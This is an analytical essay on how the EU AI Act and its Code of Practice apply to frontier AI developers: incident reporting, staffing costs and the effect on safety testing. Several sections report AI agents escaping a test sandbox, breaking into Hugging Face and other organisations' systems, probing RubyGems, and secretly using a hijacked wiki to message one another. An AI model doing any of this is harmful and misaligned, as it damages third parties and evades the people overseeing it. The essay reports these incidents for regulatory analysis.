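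In November 2025 the Commission published a template for serious incident reports. Filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. This should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases, although a report can still lead to awkward questions.

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't address a failure to notice one. If agents misuse a website in May and their developer finds out in September, a report in September can be on time. Companies that monitor better therefore have more to report, which gives them a reason to monitor less. The Code relies on its separate duty to monitor models to counter that incentive.

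### Did the July 2026 break-ins count as serious incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Whether providers must report incidents like these depends largely on how the reporting duty is worded.

OpenAI's evaluation began on 9 July. An agent used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet from its test environment, and OpenAI's models then entered the systems that run Hugging Face. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions but found that customers' other models and datasets weren't affected.

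Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. The test environments should have been isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords or access points that required no login, so they didn't need to find a new flaw.

The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case under Article 3(49). Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models probably isn't critical infrastructure. The attack most plausibly qualifies as serious harm to property, but only if compromised servers count as damaged property and the clean-up cost counts as serious. Access to personal data could also have breached fundamental rights rules, but there is no clear evidence of that.

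The question is much easier to answer under the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A model that hacks into another company's production systems has caused a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense of the term. Whether Anthropic's three cases qualify depends somewhat more on what the models did once inside.

### Do the duties cover a model that isn't on the market?

The larger dispute is whether the reporting duty covers models that have not been placed on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and he reads Article 55(1)(c) as covering only models already placed on the market. The evaluation was internal, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released.

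In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) take the opposite view of this incident, arguing that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Both positions can be reasonable partly because the attack involved two models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July. If it was already available in the EU when the attack happened, OpenAI had reporting duties for at least one of the models involved. The AI Office would have a weaker case if the unreleased model had carried out the same attack alone.

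Hardwareluxx mentions another reason the exemption might not apply: it doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". Although an agent on the open internet is in the real world, the Act uses the phrase for tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI planned no such test.

According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official argued more broadly to Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market. This fits the exemption's purpose, which is to let developers experiment freely before release because their experiments don't yet affect anyone else. That reason no longer applies once a model attacks another company. But Article 2(8) contains no such condition, so a court might not accept the argument.

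Virkkunen has also defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. The text partly supports her, since Article 55(1)(b) includes risks from a model's development. A company that later releases a model must have assessed those risks, including any escape, but a company that never releases the model can argue that no provider's duty ever applied to it.

Küsters is probably right about a model that its developer never releases, at least under the Act alone. He also sensibly proposes that the Commission clarify how companies have to report serious incidents from tests before release, either through the Code or in guidance on Article 55. The most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities happen before release, so an escape is especially likely then.

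### What the companies told the AI Office

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before the public knew, officials confirmed on 31 July in a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement only after Hugging Face's disclosure, it probably met the Code's five-day deadline.

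A briefing isn't necessarily a formal report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Virkkunen told ECO that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents. The reports aren't public, so outsiders can't judge whether they were complete.

The record is worse for two other incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when.

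Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation that it had carries more weight, because he speaks for the institution that receives the reports. Perhaps OpenAI reported the incident only after it became public, which would partly explain the confusion. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they confirmed it, so a report that late would be hard to describe as "without undue delay", if the duty applied at all. Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable damage there.

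The other incident involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. On 11 September independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

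Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. The law gives it room to do so, because OpenAI says the agents harmed nobody. But if a company only has to report harm it has confirmed, it can delay reporting by investigating slowly. The Code partly prevents this, since its deadlines depend on the model's involvement and a first report can be brief. In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster and disclosed further cases.

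### The warning of 11 September

On the day the RubyGems findings came out, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's daily press briefing. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Four days earlier, he had said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to state precisely what measures a company planned.

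Cornelißen points out that the Commission hadn't previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Still, Regnier was describing powers in the Act and announced no procedure. A recall would have been a poor response to the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible wasn't for sale. An order to reduce risks would have been more useful. For example, the Commission could require better isolation and monitoring during tests of any model that OpenAI intends to offer in the EU.

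### What had followed by December

When Regnier gave the warning, the Commission hadn't said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received the August requests. It named both in October, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen said then that some companies were under so much competitive pressure that they might release products without testing them enough. She also suggested that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

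Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies, but the facts don't show that the procedure has gone that far. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying in Dublin that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Those are the same general subjects as in August.

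The Commission sent specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November, after OpenAI and Anthropic had answered its first round. Virkkunen announced the new questions in Lisbon a few days later. She said the AI Office was still analysing the first answers and had seen the companies' incident reports, but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that other companies had had incidents too, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

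In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and where the EU was affected. According to Uuk's newsletter, it also wanted to know how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Another question was about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If that is true, it affects the Code's whole system of incident reporting, because companies can't report incidents they don't detect.

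Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts with requests for information and could also open investigations. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want it to move faster. In a letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, they called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

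The Commission's slower approach has some merit. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and a fine based on a contested reading of Article 2(8) could fail in court. The companies could also point out that the July incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission has a stronger case over anything they have done since August, including their answers to its requests.

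The Commission can test a model that is already on sale in the EU without first settling the dispute over Article 2(8). An Article 92 evaluation would show whether the model's safeguards work as its provider claims, and the Commission could run one without accusing anyone of a breach.

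## What staff and money does compliance take?

A company needs people who can tell the Commission what it has tested, how it protects its models and who approved a release. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to decide who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people appropriate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code doesn't specify how many people this takes. The AI Office's own staffing is easier to establish than that of the companies it supervises.

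### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility for systemic risk into four parts.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should have it | What a small company may do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or an independent council | Rely mainly on one board member |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | No special rule |
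| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Give the task to at least one executive |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's measures are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Have the board assess the measures periodically |

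Under the Code, a company is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it follows the third column as far as its risks warrant. A company can also comply with a different structure if it shows that the structure covers the same responsibilities.

At Sollund, the invented company from the worked case, the head of research would be responsible for the biological risk because she decides how to train the model. The chief risk officer would check the uplift study and would not be allowed to run the chatbot business as well. An auditor would then check whether both had followed the Framework and report to the board.

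This structure resembles the "three lines of defence" that banks use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests how AI developers could adopt it. The research team is the first line and reports to the chief executive. Risk managers are the second line and internal auditors are the third, and both report to the board. The second line can include the legal, security and technical safety teams. But if a safety team reports to the head of research, it is in practice part of the first line, so someone else has to do the independent checking.

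The Code doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto, so the other executives could overrule her if she wanted to delay a launch. Sollund would have to describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed, which might make the executives more careful.

On 28 October 2026, nearly three months after enforcement began, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these rules. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the one most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the measures, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommends what to do first under each.

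Signatories have accepted that the Code must be read in line with AI Office guidance. Whether a research report counts as guidance is debatable, but a company that departs from the checklist should probably be ready to explain why. Smaller companies can argue for a simpler structure under the principle of proportionality, which the report also considers.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee how it allocates staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. Computing power matters because evaluators may need the same chips that the research team wants for its next training run. The amounts must be "appropriate" for the risks, and the Code leaves the company to work out what that means.

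Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, which is harder to check. The Code suggests signs of a healthy one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that people use, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking. For example, a bonus that depends on launching by a certain date would give an evaluator a reason to overlook a bad result. Companies should also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities in good faith.

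### Who does the work

The Act and the Code create several kinds of work, and most of them need more than one profession.

| Work | How often | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Reassessment at least every 12 months once a model is on the market | Managers to decide which risks are acceptable, evaluation researchers to define the tiers, security engineers, and lawyers to check the text |
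| Model evaluations | Full assessments before release and after major changes, with lighter tests in between | Evaluation researchers, subject experts such as biologists, and software engineers |
| Model Report | For each release, with updates | Mainly evaluation researchers and security engineers, with managers to justify the release |
| Protection against theft and tampering | All the time | Security engineers |
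| Incident process | Constant monitoring, and first reports within 2 to 15 days | Security engineers to find out what happened, lawyers to decide whether to report it, and a manager to approve the report |
| EU representative | A standing appointment for companies based outside the EU | Lawyers or compliance specialists, often from another firm |
| Answers to requests for information | Whenever the Commission asks | Lawyers to coordinate, and the technical teams to supply the facts |

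The incident process may be the hardest to staff. A first report has to cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities, though the root cause analysis can come later. The shortest deadline is two days, and the Code specifies business days elsewhere but not here. If a company learns on a Friday evening that its model was involved in an incident, it will need engineers and a lawyer to work that weekend.

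The EU representative's role takes less work. Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative checks that the company has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Mätzler lists appointing a representative among the preparations the AI Office expected companies to have made by August 2026. His firm sells this service, but the Act requires the appointment.

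A signatory must keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, but it needn't collect these records in one place until the Commission asks for them. This saves time at first, but when a request arrives, somebody has to find the records, and the researcher who made the decision may have left the company.

### A rough estimate for one company

Suppose Sollund does three full assessments a year and assigns five people to each of the four specified risks. Each assessment takes the 20 business days in the Code's example:

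3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 working days

That is about 5.5 full-time jobs at 220 working days a year. If Sollund also wants one person watching for intruders day and night, it needs another 5.3, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 1,650. Adding a risk executive, an auditor, two lawyers and someone to coordinate the reports brings the total to about 16 full-time jobs.

At €200,000 per job, including overheads, these people would cost €3.2 million a year. This is closer to a minimum than a full budget, because salaries at leading developers can be much higher and the estimate leaves out computing power, outside evaluators, secure hardware and the engineers who build the safeguards. For comparison, RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4.

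The total depends on how many people each task takes, but much of the work doesn't grow with the company. Sixteen compliance staff would make up 20% of an 80-person company but about 0.3% of a 5,000-person company.

### Why real figures would be hard to interpret

In the opinion piece *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team at a leading developer preparing its first Model Report. He uses the scene to illustrate his argument for common reporting formats. He describes the team's tasks but doesn't estimate its size or cost.

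Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. The law's cost includes only work that companies would not have done anyway. A company's own account like this can show which work it counts towards compliance, but not how much of that work the law added. Leading developers had safety policies and red teams before the Code existed.

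Job advertisements have the same weakness. A company that needs a security engineer for commercial reasons might mention the AI Act because dealing with it is part of the job. A survey of AI governance staff could show the trend better, but most of these staff probably work at firms that use AI and have no duties under Article 55.

Frameworks aren't a reliable guide to staffing either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion for whether a company has "an executive risk officer with sufficient resources". The evidence used is a management role described in the framework, so a company could meet the criterion with an executive who has no staff.

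The AI Office can find out more because a signatory's Model Report must describe the access and other resources its evaluation teams received, and the Office can ask follow-up questions. It could eventually publish totals or ranges without naming companies, which would help the public judge complaints about cost.

### Lighter rules for small companies

The relief for small companies mostly covers governance and paperwork. Besides the simpler structures under Measure 8.1, they may put less detail in their Model Reports if their size and capacity require it. They can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations and with giving evaluators free access after release. The Office "may" provide support or resources, so this help isn't guaranteed.

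The tests, safeguards and security still have to match the risk. A small company whose model helps people make biological weapons needs the same protection as a large one, because the danger doesn't depend on the company's size. The relief for small companies therefore leaves most of the expensive work in place.

The relief for smaller companies can also go to well-funded ones. Under the EU's usual definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. A start-up with 100 employees, €2 billion from investors and hardly any sales could qualify, unless it is part of a larger group. The Code extends the relief to small mid-caps, which can have up to 749 employees. A start-up that can pay for a training run above the compute threshold can presumably also afford a chief risk officer,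 but it may have trouble finding enough evaluators.

Companies of any size can save some work by covering several models in one Model Report, if the assessments depend on each other, and by referring to information the AI Office already has. The Code also encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. If three companies used the same test environment for cyberattacks, they would have to build it only once, though each would still have to run its own tests.

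### The AI Office's own staff

The AI Office's safety unit, A3, is responsible for the most advanced models. Counts of its staff in summer and autumn 2026 range from about 35 to 40. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, in which the Croatian outlet tportal relays a Politico report, gives 37. The New York Times put it at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but AP probably meant the existing unit, because the number is so close to the other counts.

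The AI Office has about 145 employees in total, according to a Commission official cited in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article in the Swedish Dagens PS. The article also cites an estimate that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's web edition. A year later the safety unit had little more than a third of that 100.

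If 37 people supervise between 5 and 15 providers, that is about 2.5 to 7 people per provider, and some of them also have to write guidance and run meetings. An evaluation under Article 92 with five testers for each of the four specified risks would occupy 20 people, more than half the unit. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it would compete with the developers for them.

Hiring is slow partly because EU pay scales can't match what AI companies offer. The chairs recommended copying the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff much more than government usually does, recruits quickly and sends people to California to find candidates. tportal reports that the unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, throughout the work on the Code. Matthieu Delescluse took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU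 telecoms policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety.

With so few people, the Office has to choose what to check. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Dagens PS against spending all the enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. The Office could follow both pieces of advice by checking a few companies for every kind of risk, but it would have to leave the other companies largely alone, and they would then have less reason to spend money on compliance.

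### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its models broke into three outside organisations. That is about four times the number of people in the AI Office's safety unit and more than nine times the number estimated for Sollund.

The incidents look like the main cause. Writing reports for the EU doesn't take 150 engineers, and an AI developer whose models break into other people's computers has commercial reasons to act quickly. Some of the work, particularly on reliability, also has little to do with Article 55.

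But the law may have contributed. Enforcement had just begun, so legal pressure came at almost the same time as pressure from the incidents. The Code also requires a signatory to reassess its Framework if an incident suggests that its risks are unacceptable, and to plan remedies if it might otherwise fail to follow the Framework, so Anthropic, as a signatory, would have had to consider changes even if its customers hadn't cared.

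Anthropic's decision suggests that a serious incident can lead a company to reassign far more people in a month than the Code's staffing rules seem to require, though one case can't establish how much the law matters. The law might matter more a year later, when the incidents get less attention and the product teams want their engineers back. If Anthropic still needs those engineers to keep its risks acceptable, Measure 8.2 gives the AI Office grounds to object to their return.

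### Does compliance drain safety teams or strengthen them?

Compliance may take skilled people away from safety research. Few researchers can design a good test for biological risks, and those same people can also explain its results to a regulator. Christoph warns that a company may have to prepare five different packages of documents if regulators don't agree on a common format. Each would take time that researchers could spend finding better safeguards.

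The chairs wrote in 2025 that the AI Office's staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, so it was nobody's job to follow the frontier of AI development. Something similar could easily happen in a company that gives its safety researchers a deadline every few weeks.

Lawyers and managers can do much of the compliance work, and a good evaluation is often research in its own right. Companies can also reuse documents. The November 2025 version of METR's example Framework draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice but also on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. If one Framework can satisfy both, a company that already complies with one has less work to do for the other.

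The opposite claim is that compliance gives safety teams money and influence. Before the Code, a head of safety who wanted more computing power had to persuade colleagues that safety tests were worth delaying a product. Now she can also point out that the company has promised adequate computing budgets for evaluations, must tell the AI Office what resources the evaluators received, and could be fined if it breaks the law. This should help most at companies whose safety teams usually lose such arguments.

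The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leadership commitment and incentives often affect how risk management works in practice. For example, a chief executive who sees the Code as paperwork could hire a few lawyers, put them in charge of risk and leave the safety researchers with no more influence than before.

A large developer can hire people to write the reports, so the gain in standing probably outweighs the lost research time. A company with five safety researchers may need the same five to run the tests, write the Model Report and answer the Commission. The Code lets such a company write a shorter report, but a ready-made test from the AI Office would probably help more.

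## Have the rules changed developers' robustness work?

The rules have clearly changed what developers document. There is much less evidence that they have changed how hard developers attack their own models in testing, or how well the safeguards withstand attacks. Most of this testing and safeguard work started before the duties applied, and developers had other reasons to do it.

### What would count as an effect

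An effect of the rules could show up in several ways. Developers might have started a new kind of test, or done far more of an existing one, after the duties began on 2 August 2025. They might give the law as their reason. Signatories of the Code might also do things that similar companies that haven't signed it don't.

Another part of the AI Act has had a clear effect. Since August 2026, providers have had to mark AI-generated text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* reports that Anthropic, like several other big providers, announced that month that it would watermark text from future Claude models to comply with the Act (Uuk, 2026). This was a new practice for Claude. No developer seems to have named the Act as the reason for a new defence against jailbreaks.

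Timing alone cannot establish whether the law changed developers' testing. The first draft of the Code came out in November 2024, so a developer that improved its testing in spring 2025 may have been preparing for the duty. The law could also have stopped companies from cutting tests they already ran, an effect that would not show up in a comparison of 2024 with 2026.

### Before and after August 2025

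The main defences against jailbreaks are older than the duty. In early 2025 Anthropic described constitutional classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules, and that May it used them to protect Claude Opus 4. Refusal training and usage monitoring began even earlier.

Company frameworks also predate the Code. OpenAI has had one since 2023, well before drafting began. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it promised safeguards during development as well. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. This version, published three months before the final Code, is already close to what the Code requires on risk acceptance and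 responsibility.

External testing also began before the duty took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after that date, so much of the testing must have taken place earlier. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside groups that tested the model, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes. Although one of the nine, Microsoft's red team, belongs to a major investor in OpenAI, the list is still long for a company that had no legal duty to use outside testers.

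There is no sign that outside evaluators have since been given more time. The longest continuous access any of them had to GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks. A year later, SecureBio got four days with GPT-6 Astra. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the longest among nine evaluators and the second is for only one. Still, SecureBio's four days would be unusual if the Code had led OpenAI to give evaluators much more time.

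Safeguard testing is the kind of robustness work most likely to have grown. In 2026 OpenAI ran a large automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and Astra later refused far more requests in the company's own jailbreak tests. Both came after the duty took effect, but OpenAI's models were also getting much better at hacking, so the company would have wanted stronger safeguards even without an EU AI law.

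Before-and-after comparisons are least useful for security, because nobody has published inspections from both sides of August 2025.

### What OpenAI attributes to the law

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, which says the company has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". But on testing, OpenAI lists things it has done "for years": extensive tests before release, published system cards, and a network of outside red-teamers. It doesn't name any test or safeguard that it added because of the Code.

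The same statement is more specific about watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated content. OpenAI directly links its plans to extend these measures to text and other formats with its commitments under a second EU code, on transparency. Since the company credits EU rules when they have led to new technical work, the lack of any mention of new adversarial tests is stronger evidence that the rules haven't led to any. It isn't proof, because a company also has a reason to present its safety work as something it always wanted to do.

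OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows the law's influence more clearly. It is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and it also serves as the framework required by California's frontier AI law. Some of its provisions are explicitly labeled as EU provisions. OpenAI will update a Model Report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, and every six months it will consider updating the reports for its most capable models. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. If a yearly review finds that OpenAI isn't following the Code, it will draw up a plan to fix the problem.

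The security section also follows the Code closely, with entries on protecting unreleased parameters, hardening the interfaces to them, insider threats and security assurance, in the same order as Appendix 4. But it doesn't specify which attackers the protection should stop, which is the main point of a Security Goal. OpenAI also writes there that it runs models in sandboxes with limited outside connections by default. Yet matching the Code on paper did not stop its agents from breaking out of a test environment in July 2026.

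The most interesting change concerns harmful manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. Three months later, the final Code made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework now covers it. The Code is the most likely reason OpenAI brought the risk back.

However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it, although the Code asks for measurable ones. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, since an influence operation may consist of thousands of posts that look suspicious only when seen together. But because OpenAI prefers monitoring, the Code has so far brought manipulation back into the document without leading to much of a test for it.

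### Comparing OpenAI's text with a template

METR's template for a hypothetical developer gives some indication of which parts of a company's framework exist because of the Code. The November 2025 version marks which passages derive from the Code or the AI Act, which from California's law, and which from neither. METR says the template doesn't represent what it would recommend without legal requirements, so METR at least thinks some of these passages are there only because of the law.

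The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, so even a best practice that the Code never mentions can be part of complying with it. METR marks such practices as not directly derived from either law. Nobody could tell from the text alone whether a real company adopted such a practice by choice or because of that general requirement.

The template is more useful as a standard for comparison, because it shows how a company that wanted to follow the Code closely might word its promises.

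| Subject | METR's template, November 2025 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluators | They get access for each identified risk, unless the model is similarly safe or safer | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts |
| Lighter tests during development | At fixed points, such as each doubling of effective compute and before more teams get access | "From time to time", for example when OpenAI releases an updated model |
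| Every six months after release | A full risk assessment, with a few exceptions | A decision on whether the Model Report needs an update, with similar exceptions |

(Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

OpenAI's wording is looser in every row. On external evaluators, it is also looser than the Code, which requires outside testing unless an exemption applies. The AI Office receives the full Framework and the public only a summary, so the looser wording doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking its commitments. But the public text also doesn't show that the Code has turned voluntary outside testing into a firm promise.

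### Do signatories behave differently?

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' disclosures with the testing rules in Appendix 3 of the Code. The table combines the institute's findings on external testing and elicitation, and shows which models came out after the duty began.

| Developer and model | Signed the safety chapter? | Released after 2 August 2025? | Reports elicitation? | Reports external testing? |
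|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by unnamed testers |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | No | No | Yes, by unnamed testers |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Apparently not | Yes | No | Yes, by a Chinese state institute |
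| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No | Yes | No | No |

At first sight, signing seems to matter a lot. All four signatories report some external testing, and Z.ai is the only other developer that does. Only signatories report elicitation. For example, Google gave its model 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of its model for CBRN risks.

The release dates weaken this conclusion. Google reported its elicitation for a model released before the duty applied, so the gap between Google and Meta already existed. Most likely, companies that already tested thoroughly found it easy to sign a Code that would commit them to thorough testing. xAI's blank entry for elicitation doesn't show that it ignored its commitments, since it released Grok-4 before it signed.

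A "no" in the table means only that the institute found no mention. Much of the information on external testing comes from the companies' own answers to a survey. xAI reported giving outsiders access for more than five weeks, longer than OpenAI or Google. Z.ai reported sharing a helpful-only or base model with no limit on queries, and letting evaluators publish without its approval after release. Google's outside testers got only black-box access, though with the safety filters off, and Google's own experts wrote up the results. On paper, Z.ai's terms were better than Google's, but its evaluator answers to a Chinese ministry and looked at "general safety issues".

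Comparing signatories with non-signatories can show at most the effect of signing. Article 55 binds Meta and Alibaba as much as OpenAI if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, so the law itself might have changed what both groups do. Meta's framework predates the duty and includes capability thresholds, which METR found in the policies of nine developers.

One round of results, in which half the models predate the duty, can't show whether the Code has changed developers' work. A better comparison would follow the same eight companies over several models. If xAI began to report elicitation after signing while Meta and Alibaba still didn't, the case that the Code had an effect would be much stronger.

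### Why developers might have done the work anyway

Developers don't want to be the company whose model helped someone build a weapon. That fear alone can lead them to fund a lot of red-teaming. Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security work suggests that the break-ins of July 2026 added to the fear.

Business customers also push developers to make their models secure and robust. OpenAI says its security programme follows ISO standards for information security and undergoes SOC 2 audits. Large firms commonly ask software suppliers for such certificates, whether or not the software uses AI. Customers also care about jailbreaks. A bank, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to insult people or leak account details. Customers put less pressure on developers to prevent misuse for biological weapons, since few would notice if a safeguard were missing.

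American state laws overlap with the Code as well. OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk partly by California's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The document the EU calls a Model Report also serves as the transparency report California requires. New York's law on frontier AI takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the EU repealed Chapter V, OpenAI would still have to publish a framework under California law, but it could drop the six-monthly reviews and the oversight by its Irish board.

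The companies also influenced the Code. OpenAI took part in the drafting, according to its July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024). Many of the Code's ideas, such as capability tiers with matching safeguards, came from policies that developers had already adopted. A close match between the Code and OpenAI's practice would therefore be likely even if the Code had changed nothing.

### What a legal floor adds

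The strongest argument that the rules have had a large effect is that developers would now find it much harder to abandon practices that used to be voluntary. Before August 2025, OpenAI could have stopped publishing system cards or cut its red team, and critics could only have complained. The law now requires the testing, and the Commission can demand the records.

Minimum requirements matter most when developers want to do less than they require. Competition between developers has become fiercer, and every week of testing delays a launch. If testing standards would otherwise have slipped in 2026, then keeping them the same is an achievement. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules, so whether one believes they had this effect depends on how strong one thinks the pressure to test less is. The short time SecureBio had with Astra suggests that the pressure is strong and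 that the minimum is not yet very high.

The law may have had more influence on companies that had done little safety work before it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams and frameworks to build on, but a smaller signatory may have had to write its first Framework because of the Code. These smaller companies get little attention, and there is hardly any public evidence about them.

The effect might also reach beyond Europe. Christoph argues that EU rules spread when it is cheaper to write one set of documents for every regulator than a separate set for each. OpenAI's joint framework for the EU and California fits this prediction, although the borrowed definition of catastrophe shows that California's rules can also spread to Europe.

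The main objection is that the companies still decide how strict the minimum standard is. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office has to enforce definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these were choices. She wants a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without requiring companies to make particular ones.

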